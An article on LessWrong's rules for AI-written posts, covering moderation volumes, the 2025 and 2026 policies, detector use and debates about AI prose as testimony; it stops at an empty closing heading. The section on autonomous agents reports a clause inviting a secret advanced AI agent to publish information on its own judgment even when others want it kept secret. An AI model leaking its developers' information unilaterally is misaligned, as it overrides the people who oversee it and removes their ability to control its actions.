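# LessWrong's policy on AI-written posts and the moderation experience behind it

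## The forum, the submissions it was receiving, and the rules of March 2025

LessWrong is an online forum about human reasoning and, increasingly, artificial intelligence. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher, founded it in 2009 for readers of the Sequences, his long series of blog posts on rationality. One motive, according to LessWrong's *New User's Guide*, was the hope that better reasoning would help people think about AI. Much of the public argument over AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems reliably pursue what people intend, now takes place there. LessWrong is integrated with the Alignment Forum, a smaller site for technical alignment research whose posts also appear on LessWrong.

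Oliver Habryka, who posts as habryka, runs Lightcone Infrastructure, the organisation that builds and moderates the site. The developer jimrandomh announced the rules of March 2025. Three other moderators, Raemon, Ruby and RobertM, supplied many of the figures and explanations that outsiders rely on.

Readers vote posts and comments up or down, and the resulting score, called karma, helps determine how prominently the site displays them. Users who have earned more karma cast heavier votes. Comments also have a separate vote for agreement, so readers can upvote a good argument even if they reject its conclusion. The software flags users with a negative karma total, or with several downvoted submissions in a row, for moderators to review again.

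Readers can vote on a text only once it is public, and moderators read every new user's first post and first comment before either goes live. They usually watch the next few submissions as well. After that the newcomer becomes what LessWrong's team calls an approved user, whose posts appear without review. New users also start with a limit of three comments a day and one post a week, according to LessWrong's advice to commenters, and the comment limit loosens as they gain karma. Rejected texts go on a public page without their authors' names, so that anyone can question the moderators' decisions. The team holds newcomers who write about AI to a particularly high standard because so many of them choose that subject. Moderators can respond to users who make the site worse with warnings, then rate limits, then temporary bans, and then permanent ones.

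All of this depends on a moderator being able to size up a stranger's text quickly.

### What moderators were receiving

Large language models (LLMs), the AI systems behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude, made that harder. Before them, a long, grammatical essay was at least weak evidence that somebody had worked on it. A LessWrong team member wrote in the thread under the announcement of the new rules that the site was receiving four or five LLM-written posts a day, and that they were "very evidently much worse" than the others. Sometimes one got through and readers complained.

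A commenter named Anders Lindström objected that the rules carried no sanctions and that nobody could enforce them. Raemon, a moderator, replied that the team rejects content that looks machine-generated, warns the user, and eventually deletes or bans, and that it was doing so to several users a day. The reply appears in *All of Raemon's Comments + Replies*, the site's running list of Raemon's remarks. Habryka added that most contributions come from people who have dealt with each other at length, so a newcomer who lies to moderators about using AI will not get away with it for long. Habryka also said that a written policy made the team comfortable banning the people it caught.

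The moderators' attention was scarce. One of them aimed to spend a few minutes on each new user and found it "very helpful to be able to rely on style cues". A few minutes is too short to check the argument of a long essay on AI, but a moderator can recognise typical chatbot writing in seconds, so style became the main clue.

In a comment marked as a personal view and not the team's, Raemon wrote that some LLM submissions were about as good as the bottom quarter of what the site already published. That bottom quarter was itself below the standard the team wanted. Moderators let it in only because checking it properly took too much effort, and they relied on automatic rate limits to contain the damage. Those limits could not handle an influx of machine-written text. Raemon guessed that AI content would have to match at least the better half of users' writing, and perhaps the top quarter, before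 admitting it did the site any good. The threshold is this high because of the volume of submissions, since moderators have to spend time checking even the tolerable ones.

The flow of submissions grew over the following months. Around July 2025, Raemon wrote in *Raemon's Shortform*, a thread of brief notes, that 10 to 20 new users a day were submitting posts presenting themselves as case studies in having discovered an "emergent, recursive process" while talking to an LLM. The evidence was usually a transcript in which the user had led a chatbot into playing an awakening mind, and the prose generally looked AI-generated too.

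A table by RobertM gave a lower figure, an average of about eight a day for the latest month, with an upward trend, compared with fewer than one a day in earlier periods. The table left out comments, which came to another 80 or so that month. Adding them gives around eleven submissions a day, near the bottom of Raemon's range. Raemon was still a little puzzled, because the morning queue usually held about 30 new users and sometimes 60. The team seemed to reject more than half of them, probably more than three quarters, as LLM "slop". Raemon suspected that the queue built up when moderators put off an annoying task. These figures are moderators' working estimates and do not all count the same thing, so the increase from four or five a day in March to eight or more in the summer is only a rough measure of growth. The increase from under one a day is too large to be explained by differences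 in counting.

The submissions came partly because chatbots were recommending the forum. A commenter spent 20 minutes asking several of them, including Grok and ChatGPT, where to publish material of this sort, and LessWrong was on every list. The forum was therefore getting far more of these authors than its size would suggest, so its numbers are a poor guide to how common such experiences are among LLM users.

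### A forerunner

The essayist Gwern, a long-standing pseudonymous contributor, had proposed a rule for this situation in 2024. Under *LLM Acceptable-Use Policy*, people can post unedited model output in a quotation block to show what a model writes, but they must improve any output they post in place of their own contribution. That means checking that the references exist and support the claims, fixing any errors, and making sure that an LLM's edits to a human draft are improvements.

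Gwern argued that a comment should never take much less effort to write than to read, because readers give it their time in good faith, assuming the writer took trouble over it. Anyone who wants a chatbot's unimproved answer can get it themselves. Gwern wanted moderators and voters to treat comments that only pass on such answers as spam, with downvotes and bans, but did not want to ban AI itself and was still excited about its use in thinking and writing. According to a note on the page, LessWrong's own policy dates from 24 March 2025 and takes a similar approach.

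### What the rules required

The policy opened with a warning that pasting in an essay from a language model "will not typically meet LessWrong's standards", and it told users not to submit LLM text that they had edited only lightly or not at all. People could still use AI as a writing or research assistant, on these conditions:

- The author must have added significant value beyond what the AI produced, and the result must meet a high standard.
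- The author must vouch for everything in it.
- As a rough guideline, the author should spend at least one minute per 50 words.
- The text should contain nothing that the author cannot verify, has not verified or does not understand.
- The author should not use the stereotypical writing style of an AI assistant.

Under the time guideline, a 1,500-word post requires 30 minutes. An adult reading about 250 words a minute would finish it in six, which leaves time for two careful readings and about 18 minutes of changes. This matches jimrandomh's explanation that the guideline allows enough time to read the content several times and edit it significantly. It also satisfies Gwern's principle, at least when the author's time is compared with a single reader's. Moderators could not see how long an author had spent, so the guideline helped well-meaning authors understand what "significant" editing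 meant, but careless ones could ignore it without risk.

The requirement to verify guards against invented claims, which even experienced users run into. One member of the team often wrote with base models, which are LLMs not yet trained to be assistants. Once, while continuing an argument about near-death experiences, the model added that the writer had been through more than five of them, which would have been a strong argument but was false. Smaller inventions were frequent and easy to miss, and the writer had to read everything three or four times to catch them.

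The ban on assistant style was the main constraint in practice, since a writer could put in the time, stand behind every claim and please readers but still break it. Two exchanges in the thread show how it applied. In the first, a commenter pointed out that somebody could prompt a model with "write an essay about how the field of alignment is misguided", proofread the result and apparently comply. Another commenter answered that such a text would almost certainly fail because it would read like typical LLM writing. In the second, a user who described Claude as 40 to 50 percent of their thinking process asked for a judgment on two of their own comments, one written with Claude's help, which had 13 upvotes, and one written unaided, which had one. The person who replied said that the first seemed acceptable on most counts but failed on style, and that a warning would have been plausible. They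 also thought the unaided comment was better, despite the votes.

The moderators made no exceptions based on an author's reasons for using AI. When someone asked about using it because of a mental disability, they replied that people often raised ADHD or writing in a second language, but that the reason for using a model does not change the quality of its output. The team also did not have time to decide which claims were legitimate.

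Two kinds of AI text were exempt from the quality requirement. One was text in a collapsible section, a part of the post that stays hidden until the reader opens it. An author could put any amount of unedited AI text there, as long as the section was labeled as AI-written and the post made sense to someone who never opened it. The policy's example was a research conversation with a chatbot that the author wants to share. Collapsible sections had previously worked only in posts, and drafting the policy prompted the team to make them work in comments too.

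Authors could also quote AI output in order to discuss it. They had to mark it as a quotation and record how they had produced it, such as the model and prompt they used. The output itself had to be the subject of the analysis, so that human-written text could not replace it, and the author's own writing had to have substance and meet the site's standards. Both allowances required that readers could always tell which words were the AI's, and that the human's words were worth reading without them. The standard was lower for Quick Takes, the site's format for short informal posts, but a human-written portion still had to meet it.

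### Autonomous agents

The last part of the policy covered AI agents, programs that can act on their own, and addressed them as "you". An agent could type text, press the submit button and be a co-author. In nearly all cases it had to work with a human who put substantial thought, effort and time into the content and vouched for the result, and the primary author had to be an existing human account.

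In one exception, an agent may post without a human collaborator if it has information that is not widely known and a "thought-through belief" that publishing it would substantially raise the chance of a good future for humanity. It may do so even if someone would prefer the information to stay secret. An agent in doubt should contact a moderator. The exception is more likely to apply to an AI that is the only copy of itself, is unknown to the public, and matches or exceeds what most experts believe to be the frontier of capability. It is in effect a whistleblowing channel for a secret and very advanced system. The team kept this exception when it replaced most of the other rules in March 2026.

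Some readers found it strange to read a passage that was not meant for them. One called it the first policy they had seen that accounted for agents reading the terms and acting on them. Another felt oddly "left behind" as text for non-human readers becomes more common. A practical objection to the link for contacting moderators was that developers might well block websites that encourage their agents to leak, while an email address would be more likely to remain in whatever text the agent did see.

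The longest exchange was about the word "humanity". An animal advocate asked why an agent could not also post for the benefit of animals or AI systems, and compared the rule to a forum for adults that lets children speak only when it helps the adults. Someone replied that the wording was broader than it looked, because many people are distressed by animal suffering and some by possible AI suffering, so relieving either also benefits humans. The advocate objected that an animal's welfare would then count only while some human cared about it. This objection is ethically sound, but it makes little difference to the channel as written, which is for rare disclosures that bear on the whole future.

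### The later ban for first-time writers

LessWrong's team changed the policy after jimrandomh posted it. In an archived copy from early April 2025, the conditions on AI assistance applied to everyone. The team has since added a note near the top of the page that bars first-time writers from using any AI text output in their submissions and limits the guidance below it to established users.

This made added value irrelevant for newcomers. Half an hour of editing no longer helped, and moderators no longer had to estimate how much of an essay was the newcomer's own. In LessWrong's standard rejection notice, the moderators write that LLM content is generally not good enough and that they particularly do not want it from people without a track record of good contributions. One of the listed grounds for rejection is "Not obviously not Language Model", which puts the burden of proof on the author.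 Anyone who believes the moderators have made a mistake can message them and try to convince them that a person wrote the text, but the team may still decline to publish it.

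## How the rules worked in practice and why they were rewritten in 2026

RobertM announced new rules on LessWrong in March 2026 and wrote that the old policy had been "a de-facto ban on LLM use" in practice because of its clause against the stereotypical style of an AI assistant. Moderators had enforced the policy mostly consistently on new users but "very inconsistently" on existing ones, which RobertM attributed to how the team had set up its moderation system. Approved users' posts appeared without review, so a post could have a high score and a long discussion by the time a moderator objected, as happened at least twice in the autumn of 2025.

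### Two posts by established users

Katalina Hernandez (2025), in *The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome (a lawyer’s take)*, argued that a law banning artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities, has to name specific dangerous capabilities, because a ban on whatever might cause human extinction would apply only after the extinction. It was the second most upvoted post of its week in September. Kave, another LessWrong moderator, commented on it in an official capacity. Kave thought that a lot of the text was verbatim LLM prose, but that the post did not break the letter of the policy because Hernandez had clearly spent a long time thinking about the subject.

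Kave complained that the phrasing made it hard to trust what Hernandez wrote about her own experience, citing a sentence that began "As a lawyer, I can't overstate how badly". Someone typing those words might notice that they were too strong and tone them down, but would be more likely to accept them when reading a ready-made draft. Hernandez replied that she had written that hyperbole herself. An LLM had written the summary at the top, and she had also asked it to trim and edit the rest for readers without legal training, after someone told her that her posts were too wordy. She thought it a bit unfair to call the result "LLM writing".

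Readers disagreed about the post too. One listed signs of LLM writing in it, including heavy use of bold type, needless parentheses and a punchy line in every paragraph, but Hernandez had written one of the quoted lines without AI help. Another noticed some LLM-sounding passages but still considered the post "just straight-up fine".

Hernandez asked whether she had broken any rule and was told she had not. Kave was giving feedback and clarifying an edge case, mainly because such a popular post sets an example. Rejected authors might point to it, and Kave wanted to be able to tell them that it had been borderline. Hernandez then raised a recent post that Buck, another established user, had also written with an LLM. Kave had disliked the writing but had not noticed that it was AI, which Kave took as a sign that the post was acceptable. Buck's post also had fewer upvotes than Hernandez's.

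How a post was treated therefore depended partly on whether a moderator happened to notice the style and partly on how well the post did. Moderating case by case saves time up front and lets people dispute the details of a decision, and Kave accepted that it would probably also be inconsistent. The team had written the policy largely for flagrant cases, such as users posting the output of a ChatGPT session. Hernandez wanted a well-specified document to refer to, and suspected that legal and policy writers were at a disadvantage because their normal prose resembles a chatbot's. She decided to stop using LLMs for editing.

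The dispute in November was sharper. Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel (2025) argued in *NATO is dangerously unaware that its military edge is slipping* that cheap drones had made much of the alliance's equipment and doctrine obsolete. Habryka said the team would have rejected the post from a new user, and asked the author to put text this close to LLM output into labeled collapsible sections in future. Habryka also found the post useful. Readers discussed tanks and air power at length, and one listed a series of factual mistakes.

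Gietelink Oldenziel replied that the facts and overall structure came from a handwritten draft and that the LLM had helped turn it into flowing prose. Under the time guideline, a post of about 1,000 words needed 20 minutes of work, and the author had spent at least three hours. Removing every trace of AI style would have taken hours more and defeated the purpose of using AI. In Habryka's experience, though, a model that turns a draft into prose adds a huge number of "facts", because qualifiers and connecting words convey how sure the author is and what follows from what.

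They also disagreed about whether AI-assisted writing was normal. Gietelink Oldenziel believed that drafting with AI and editing by hand was becoming the default around the world, and would bet that a large fraction of LessWrong posts already involved AI assistance. The author offered to mark everything as AI content and let readers decide, but Habryka said that labeling human writing as AI was also against the rules. Habryka thought any softer line would mean "a pretty quick collapse of the platform" or drastic changes to its voting system, and linked to 12 obviously AI-written posts from the previous 12 hours as evidence. Moderators spent 5 to 15 minutes a day skimming and rejecting such posts, and reading each one for worthwhile ideas would have taken hours.

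The author reported spending nine times the guideline's minimum time on this post and checking the information in it. The post failed only on style, which supports RobertM's later verdict.

### What counts as LLM output

The rules of March 2026 concern how a text came about. They rest on the idea that a post is its author's testimony, so readers should be able to question the author about any sentence in it. Three kinds of text count as "LLM output":

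- text written entirely by an LLM
- text that a person wrote and an LLM then substantially edited or revised
- text that an LLM wrote and a person then edited or revised

The definition leaves out code, text that a person wrote and an LLM lightly edited, and human-written text whose facts, arguments or examples an LLM helped to find or develop. But if the author "borrows language" from the LLM, the text no longer counts as human-written.

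LLM output must go in an LLM content block, a marked section with a header naming the model. Authors can use a collapsible section instead if it contains only LLM output. If it also contains human writing, they must mark the LLM's parts with content blocks inside the section.

Under the old guideline, an author could in principle make a machine's draft acceptable by editing it with enough time and care. Under the 2026 rules, such a draft doesn't count as human writing, however long the editing takes. When a model edits a person's draft, the classification depends on the word "substantially", and RobertM's footnote to that word reads "We'll know it when we see it." In much of the discussion under the announcement, users asked where the line was.

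Habryka gave the most specific definition of light and heavy editing. Editing is light if the model makes line edits and suggests changes to a fairly small number of individual sentences. It is heavy if the model rewrites several sentences in a row or adds paragraphs. Suggestions about structure, such as moving a section earlier, are fine.

Neel Nanda, a researcher who studies the inner workings of AI models, had raised the question. Nanda often dictates a rough draft, gives Gemini the audio with samples of earlier writing, and edits the result. Read literally, the definition seemed to cover several of Nanda's popular posts. Habryka had not thought of transcription when considering the policy. He called it a completely different use and said it needs no block as long as the editing afterwards is light. Nanda proposed the wording "text written or dictated by a human", which Habryka found reasonable.

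The phrase about borrowed language also worried people. One user asked about describing an experience as "having reached equilibrium" after an LLM had suggested those words. Another called the rule unworkable because anyone who regularly talks to LLMs will pick up terms from them. The team replied that it meant whole phrases, such as the headings ChatGPT and Claude often write, not single terms or useful concepts. It also encouraged people to talk to LLMs a lot while writing.

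With these clarifications, four common ways of working sort as follows:

| How the author worked | Status | Where the text goes |
|---|---|---|
| Discussed the topic with a chatbot, then wrote the post alone | Human writing, unless whole phrases came from the chatbot | Ordinary text |
| Wrote a draft, asked an LLM for suggestions and made the changes by hand | Human writing, unless the author copied whole phrases | Ordinary text |
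| Dictated a draft and had an LLM transcribe and tidy it | Human writing if the tidying was light; LLM output if the model rewrote whole passages | Ordinary text or a content block |
| Had an LLM summarize a conversation, then heavily edited the summary | LLM output | A content block labeled "LLM+Human" |

The NATO post would probably need a content block under this definition, because a model had turned the author's draft into prose. Hernandez's summary would need one too. Whether the body of her post needed one would depend on how many consecutive sentences the LLM had rewritten, which only she could know.

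Authors who have used AI heavily but stand behind every sentence can message the team before publishing to ask permission to leave out the blocks. Habryka admitted that this was "a bit of a pain" but had no better idea. The team later advised people who are not fluent in English to write in their own language and have an LLM translate the text word for word. The result usually reads acceptably and does not set off the detectors.

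### Automatic rejection

The new rules came with stricter enforcement. LessWrong's software now screens approved users' posts much as it screens new users' posts, and rejects any post that scores above a threshold for LLM content. The team also lowered that threshold after watching submissions for a few months.

Text in a content block or collapsible section is exempt from automatic rejection. When one user asked how to quote a passage that somebody else had probably written with an LLM but had not labeled, the advice was to put it in one of these, with a label such as the author's name and "suspected LLM usage". A new user whose post consists largely of content blocks is still unlikely to get it approved. Established users may try such posts if they are confident that people want to read them, but they should watch the votes and comments closely, and the team may tell them to stop if the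 posts become a nuisance.

The detector is Pangram, a commercial product. *I spent $715 trying to claim the Pangram bounty* (Ruby, 2026) reports that the team relies on it especially for new users' first submissions, and that it flagged none of the 1,226 passages of pre-2020 LessWrong text that Ruby tried. Ruby also ran it on samples of 160 posts a year, half by new users and half by established ones. The share flagged rose from 16% in 2024 to 74% in 2026 for new users, and from 3% to 6% for established users. With 80 posts in each group, the rise among established users is two or three posts and could be chance. If the samples are typical, screening approved users affects few posts, and newcomers still account for nearly all of the problem.

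### Why some users saw a ban

A user with half-finished drafts complained that sorting out months-old text would be absurdly impractical. A moderator answered that the new rules forbade very little that the old ones had permitted, and that a draft that was hard to fit to the new rules had probably broken the old ones. The user disagreed and left the conversation.

The moderator was mostly right about the rules as written. The old rules allowed prose in the style of an AI assistant only in collapsible sections and in quotations that the author was analyzing. Authors can now put any amount of it in the body of a post if they label it. Habryka wanted the design to make clear that authors were welcome to include plenty of LLM text.

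However, the moderator's answer leaves out an important group, the people who start from an AI draft and edit it until nobody notices. The old clause on style did not apply to them, and Kave had treated Buck's post as acceptable for roughly that reason. Under the new definition, their whole text counts as LLM output. The old rule had also rarely affected established users, so they compared the new one with what they had been getting away with. RobertM's announcement itself referred to enforcing the "no LLM output" rule. One commenter called the restrictions "biochauvinism" and suggested a separate section of the site for AI-assisted posts.

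Others thought the policy too lenient. One user had not been impressed by any LLM-assisted writing they had seen and would have been happy with a complete ban, perhaps with exceptions for transcription and translation. Raemon, who was more worried than Habryka and RobertM about the effect on the site's culture, would have made the blocks look like quotations so that someone skimming could not mistake them for the main text.

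### The block that readers could not see

Raemon's suggestion concerned the part of the change that drew the most complaints. The body of a LessWrong post is in a serif font, while a content block has a sans-serif font, a header and a closing mark. The announcement contained a sample block in which Claude described the format as "visually distinct".

Many readers could not see the marking. Several thought only the first sentence or paragraph came from Claude. One was about to point out that the announcement broke its own policy, then reread it and found the block. Another read LessWrong through a feed reader, which did not show the marking. Gwern had tried the same pair of font styles to mark editors' insertions on Gwern.net, often failed to notice the difference, and switched to a monospace font.

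Habryka had made the block subtle on purpose. It was meant for readers curious about where a passage came from, and Habryka thought they could find out within five seconds by looking for the opening and closing marks, as they would with a long parenthesis. Habryka also thought a large, obtrusive box would discourage authors from labeling their text and from using AI at all. Jimrandomh replied that Habryka found the block clear because Habryka had designed it, and joked that Habryka had "serif-synaesthesia". Jimrandomh said the feedback was close to unanimous, and Habryka answered that people almost never write in to say that something worked fine.

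The subtle design did not remove the stigma either. Nanda first called the format "intrusive" and withdrew that after looking at the examples again, but said the font had a "weird vibe" that could easily come to mean "skip, not worth my time". Another reader already skipped most LLM sections. The user who would have welcomed a complete ban hoped that authors would use the blocks freely, "because then I'll know who to ignore". Readers often took the label as a reason to stop reading, and a different font would not change that. If they missed the label, they could mistake the machine's words for the author's, which the policy was meant to prevent.

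Users proposed a vertical line beside the block, a button to collapse it, a single tag for the whole post, and marking the human-written sections instead of the AI-written ones. The team was considering more distinct headings, and optional details showing the prompt and how much a person had edited the text.

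## The arguments for and against requiring human-written prose

LessWrong's rules are based on the assumption that readers need to know which words a machine wrote. People disagree about this, both on LessWrong and on the EA Forum, a similar site for the effective altruism movement, whose members try to work out how to do the most good. Some want all unmarked prose to be human-written. Others would accept machine-written prose as long as readers can tell that it is. A third group would judge a text only by its content.

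### Prose as testimony

The main argument for human prose comes from a LessWrong user called TsviBT, in *LLM-generated text is not testimony* (2025). RobertM credited the essay with substantially shaping the thinking behind the 2026 rules. It has four steps:

1. Readers care about the thinking that produced the words, even more than about the words.
2. As of 2025, LLM text has no such thinking behind it.
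3. LLM text therefore cannot do the job in communication that human text does.
4. So people should not share it as if someone had written it, and readers should not read it that way.

One objection to the first step is that two people might reach identical texts by different trains of thought, and the thinking shouldn't matter if the reader sees the same words either way. TsviBT answers that readers can't check most of what other people tell them, so they remember who has been right about what, and they ask questions. Suppose David decides to shun Alice because Carol calls her a liar and Bob calls her a cheat. If Carol and Bob both got this from Eve, David has only one witness, and he can find that out only by asking where they heard it. Nobody can trace an LLM's sentence back to a witness in this way.

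The second step drew the most disagreement. TsviBT wrote that LLM text has no mind behind it that keeps investigating, notices contradictions and later corrects itself. Commenters replied that GPT-5, given a hard scientific task, writes code, fixes its own mistakes and looks things up. TsviBT granted that models have internal states that handle grammar and facts, but said they lack the deeper processes that create new concepts. One critic would have accepted the weaker claim that models do not consistently seek to investigate. This step is explicitly about 2025, and better models could undermine it more than the other three steps.

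TsviBT added that even if LLMs are minds, their text "is not your testimony". In LessWrong's 2026 announcement, RobertM relied on this narrower point, that the author did not produce the text. The policy takes no position on whether an LLM can give testimony of its own. Plagiarism steals credit, which is the usual objection to it, but it also misinforms readers about what the author believes. If a reader asks why the author is so confident of some claim, the author may have to admit that a model wrote the sentence and that they are not that confident. RobertM thought LLM editing often misinforms readers in the same way, because authors don't notice the changes it makes to their meaning. Habryka had made a similar argument about the NATO post.

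One commenter on the essay thought ordinary good manners led to the same rule. Nearly the same objection would apply to a human ghostwriter who expanded a rough draft, but ghostwriters cost too much for this to have been a problem before.

The argument works better for some texts than others. Another commenter compared two imaginary posts. One is a 2,000-digit number that anyone can easily verify as a counterexample to the Collatz conjecture, a well-known claim about whole numbers. The other is a collection of Vietnam veterans' accounts of human rights abuses. The number would be worth just as much if an LLM had produced it, but the accounts would be worth nothing. The commenter had worried about first-person passages in Buck's LLM-written post, including one about being a teenager online. Buck then published the original draft, which contained the passages word for word. Most LessWrong posts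 contain both arguments that readers can check and remarks about the author's experience that they can't.

TsviBT also offered a test for anyone thinking of posting LLM text, which is whether it contains anything surprising. If it does and the author has not investigated the surprising part, the author does not know that it is right. An author who has investigated can write something better themselves. If nothing is surprising, there is little reason to post the text, and readers would rather have the prompt. A commenter objected that when the text came out of a long exchange, nobody could reconstruct the reasoning from a prompt alone. In that case the author can share the whole conversation, which LessWrong has allowed in collapsible sections since 2025.

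The essay is milder than the policy on edited drafts. TsviBT wrote that the objection weakens the more an author changes the LLM's text. In the comments, TsviBT extended this to authors who found nothing wrong but would have corrected any of a hundred points if they had been wrong. The 2026 rules still count an LLM's draft as LLM output, however carefully a person checks it. The testimony argument alone does not justify a rule this strict. The moderators also support it because they cannot see how carefully an author checked a draft, and they think many authors misjudge this.

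### Whether each sentence is worth reading

In a comment under the announcement labeled a "somewhat-dissenting-mod-opinion", Raemon supported restrictions on somewhat different grounds. Raemon argued that anyone who publishes a sentence implicitly vouches that it is interesting and adds something to a wider conversation, whether or not it expresses their opinion. This concerned Raemon more than false statements about the author's own experience. The argument applies to cases that the testimony argument hardly touches, such as an accurate summary of well-known facts, which contains nothing false about its author but can still waste the reader's time. Another user agreed and called writing something oneself a "proof-of-work", meaning evidence of effort that is hard to fake, although LLMs make faking it much easier.

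Raemon also cited the moderators' limited time. In LessWrong's 2025 thread, Raemon wrote that a text has to be reliably true, not just true, without taking much of the moderators' attention. Even passable AI text could build up until nobody was sure what was accurate or whether anyone endorsed it.

By 2026 Raemon thought that more than three quarters of LessWrong users would be making a mistake to give LLMs a significant part in their writing. The people Raemon would trust to do so had written several posts with over 100 karma, or obviously could. Raemon did not rely on votes to stop the rest, after seeing obvious slop reach about 20 karma. Another user offered an LLM-written comment as a decent example but, after others pushed back, decided it had less substance than they had thought. These are only anecdotes, but they suggest that readers don't always notice poor LLM writing. Raemon expected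 to reconsider once LLM writing improved.

A related argument is that good prose is a useful sign of good thinking. In *Don't Let LLMs Write For You*, Mills (2026) reports giving up much faster on a text that seems LLM-written than on one with typos. Stafiniak (2026) replies in *In Defense of Writing With an LLM*, which was written with Claude, and describes the underlying worry as being that an LLM can turn a vague idea into polished paragraphs. Stafiniak agrees that this happens, but thinks Mills dismisses a practice that can be done in a way worth defending. *Why you should almost never use AI to write anything*, an EA Forum post, argues that writing is an essential part of thinking, so people lose something by having an AI write for them even if they give it very detailed notes. TsviBT compared having an AI write for you to generating a video of your AI lookalike exercising.

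Mills also says that attentive readers will recognize AI prose and judge the author for it. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Don't Let LLMs Write For You* pointed out that plenty of long posts on X become popular with audiences who don't notice that an LLM wrote them. The commenter did not enjoy reading these posts, but their authors presumably reached more people than they would have without an LLM.

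One critic of the 2026 rules argued that another user, Seth Herd, had made contradictory claims about prose as a signal of good ideas. Herd had said that merely sounding better does not usually earn votes on LessWrong, but also that good writing helps readers find good ideas. Herd replied that both are true as long as people write their own posts, because the posts that sound better are then usually better. Herd admitted that the signal is weak and that good thinkers sometimes write badly. If Herd is right, the signal also depends on nearly everyone following the rule, since readers cannot tell which polished posts break it.

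### Disclosure and the reader's choice

Instead of requiring human-written prose, a forum could have writers disclose their AI use and let readers decide for themselves. Fairless (2026), in *Reasoning transparency demands AI-use disclosure*, urged the EA Forum and organizations that publish research to adopt strong disclosure norms. The forum introduced a disclosure rule in May 2026. Tremlett and Francis (2026), in *EA Forum LLM-use policy*, called this rule the "liberal" option, between an authoritarian ban and leaving everything to votes.

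Tremlett and Francis rejected a ban because LLMs help some writers express themselves, and not every reader objects to the result. Tremlett was surprised by how many people in a forum poll didn't object, although some of them may have been imagining an AI that wrote as well as a human. Votes alone would not work either, because LLM text was becoming harder to detect. Some posts looked worth reading but, on close inspection, contained only a couple of bullet points' worth of ideas, or none. Vasco Grilo, a forum user, objected that readers could skim such posts and downvote them. But Tremlett and Francis were worried about posts that look good at first, so a quick skim may not be enough.

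Under the first version of the rule, authors had to disclose AI writing at the top of the post. A user named Austin called this "awful", because an essay's first line should interest the reader or tell them something. Tremlett replied that disclosure is for readers, who shouldn't get halfway through a post before learning that an LLM wrote it. Austin agreed with that purpose but was tired of skipping notices from people who had used an LLM only for copy-editing or feedback, which the rule did not require them to disclose. Owen Cotton-Barratt thought a notice at the top implied that something was wrong with the post, so some authors might choose a worse way of working to avoid it. Tremlett confirmed that the rule was partly meant to discourage AI drafting slightly, and expected that posts would rarely suffer.

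In July 2026 the EA Forum stopped requiring authors to disclose AI use. Some people had written notices they did not need, while low-effort AI posts opened with a claim that the author had substantially edited and endorsed the text. The forum now runs every post through Pangram, the detector LessWrong uses, and labels posts that are partly, mostly or almost entirely AI-written. The thresholds are lenient, so some posts with a little AI text get no label. Authors can see the likely label while drafting and can dispute it with the moderators. The moderators also keep weak posts off the front page, whether or not AI wrote them. The labels now depend on the detector's accuracy rather than on authors' honesty.

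Forum users also disagreed about why it matters who wrote the sentences. Brad West argued that an author who repeats an AI's faulty research in their own words does more harm than one who checks everything and works on the wording with a model over many rounds. Dawn Drescher noted that busy senior researchers have long talked a subject through with junior colleagues, who then write it up. Nick Laing replied that votes can deal with bad research because readers can assess an argument from the outside, but readers cannot tell whose words they are reading. Laing thought undisclosed ghostwriting was wrong too. Laing considered direct contact between people as important on a forum as the quality of ideas, and accepted that the two sides might have fundamentally different values.

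Tremlett and Francis first described LessWrong's rules as further from their own, but edited the comparison after Habryka told them the two were closer. The main remaining difference is that LessWrong wants authors to mark individual passages. Neel Nanda had asked LessWrong for a tag showing how much an LLM had contributed to a whole post. The reply was that labeling a post "50% AI written" would achieve almost none of the policy's goals. A reader who sees "I was surprised by X" needs to know whether the author was surprised, which a percentage does not show. That is a good objection if the aim is to preserve testimony, but a label on the whole post is enough, and less work for authors, if the aim is only to let people avoid machine prose.

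### Judging the text by its quality

A commenter in LessWrong's 2025 thread would have welcomed a fully AI-generated post if it passed every quality check, and suggested naming the model as the main author to settle who gets credit. The reply was that people who cannot write well are usually poor judges of writing too, and that the LLM submissions the site received were much worse on average. Even if they were as good, readers could generate such text themselves with prompts suited to their interests, while human writing is scarcer.

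Nanda's popular LLM-assisted posts are the strongest argument for judging posts without regard to whether an LLM helped write them. If the 2026 rules had required content blocks for these posts, Nanda would have broken the rules or published on a personal blog. Nanda offered instead to declare the same responsibility for a post's content as for unaided writing, and to remove any false testimony the model had added.

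Habryka said that this was roughly the real standard, but had been surprised by how badly people, including many with high karma, judge whether they meet it. Another reply was that every day new users submit slop with such statements attached. None of Nanda's own posts, however, had triggered the detector or struck Habryka as slop. A moderator said that the text is acceptable if the author can answer "Why are you so confident?" without disowning the sentence.

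This protects good posts but changes the test. The published definition is about how an author produced a text, while the moderators judged Nanda's posts partly by how they read and by the detector's results. Herd saw merit in the policy but disliked the implication that the real rule was an AI detector, "including the one in [Habryka's] head". Herd also suspected that Nanda was getting a different rule from everyone else, but thought this made sense for someone with Nanda's record.

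The rules are harder on authors who mix human and AI drafting throughout a post, which LessWrong users call "cyborg" writing. One commenter said that good writing of this kind almost never divides into human blocks and AI blocks. Readers gave Jan Kulveit's posts as an example. One had always found them very valuable, even though some sentences sounded LLM-written, and thought it unfair to put them in a box that people ignore. Another had never found even moderately LLM-assisted posts worth the time. A moderator agreed that the blocks fit such writing poorly and said the team was considering finer distinctions, but every extra category makes the system harder for authors and readers to understand.

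The user JenniferRM thought that humans are bad at testimony by default, and also wanted to give models their own accounts, where they could gain and lose karma and answer for their mistakes. Separate accounts would give readers a track record to consult, which is part of what TsviBT wants from an author. They would not help with posts that a person and a model wrote together. LessWrong still requires the primary author to be a human account in nearly all cases.

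The critic who had challenged Herd argued in a long essay against the 2026 rules that posts should be judged by their quality. The critic said that LLMs save time on introductions and conclusions, smooth awkward paragraphs and translate, and that authors chose words carelessly before LLMs existed, with readers clearing up the confusion in the comments. The critic also expected a vague rule to hurt honest authors most, since they would stop using LLMs while less scrupulous authors carried on and gained a larger share of posts. The critic proposed banning LLM use in comments and Quick Takes, but in posts only where the text had minimal human input. Other suggestions were to track how much authors edit their drafts and to let readers filter for posts labeled "LLM Free".

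Herd answered that an introduction with no content should not exist, and that one with content deserves the most care because many people read nothing else. Herd also argued that heavy editing always changes the meaning, and that a rule telling authors to check closely is unenforceable. The critic compared the policy to banning cars because some people drive drunk. Herd replied that there is no breathalyzer for how much human thought went into a text. In a note later added to the essay, the critic was more sympathetic to the argument that LLMs make careful posts harder to find, but still preferred tools that measure effort directly.

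### Non-native speakers and disabled writers

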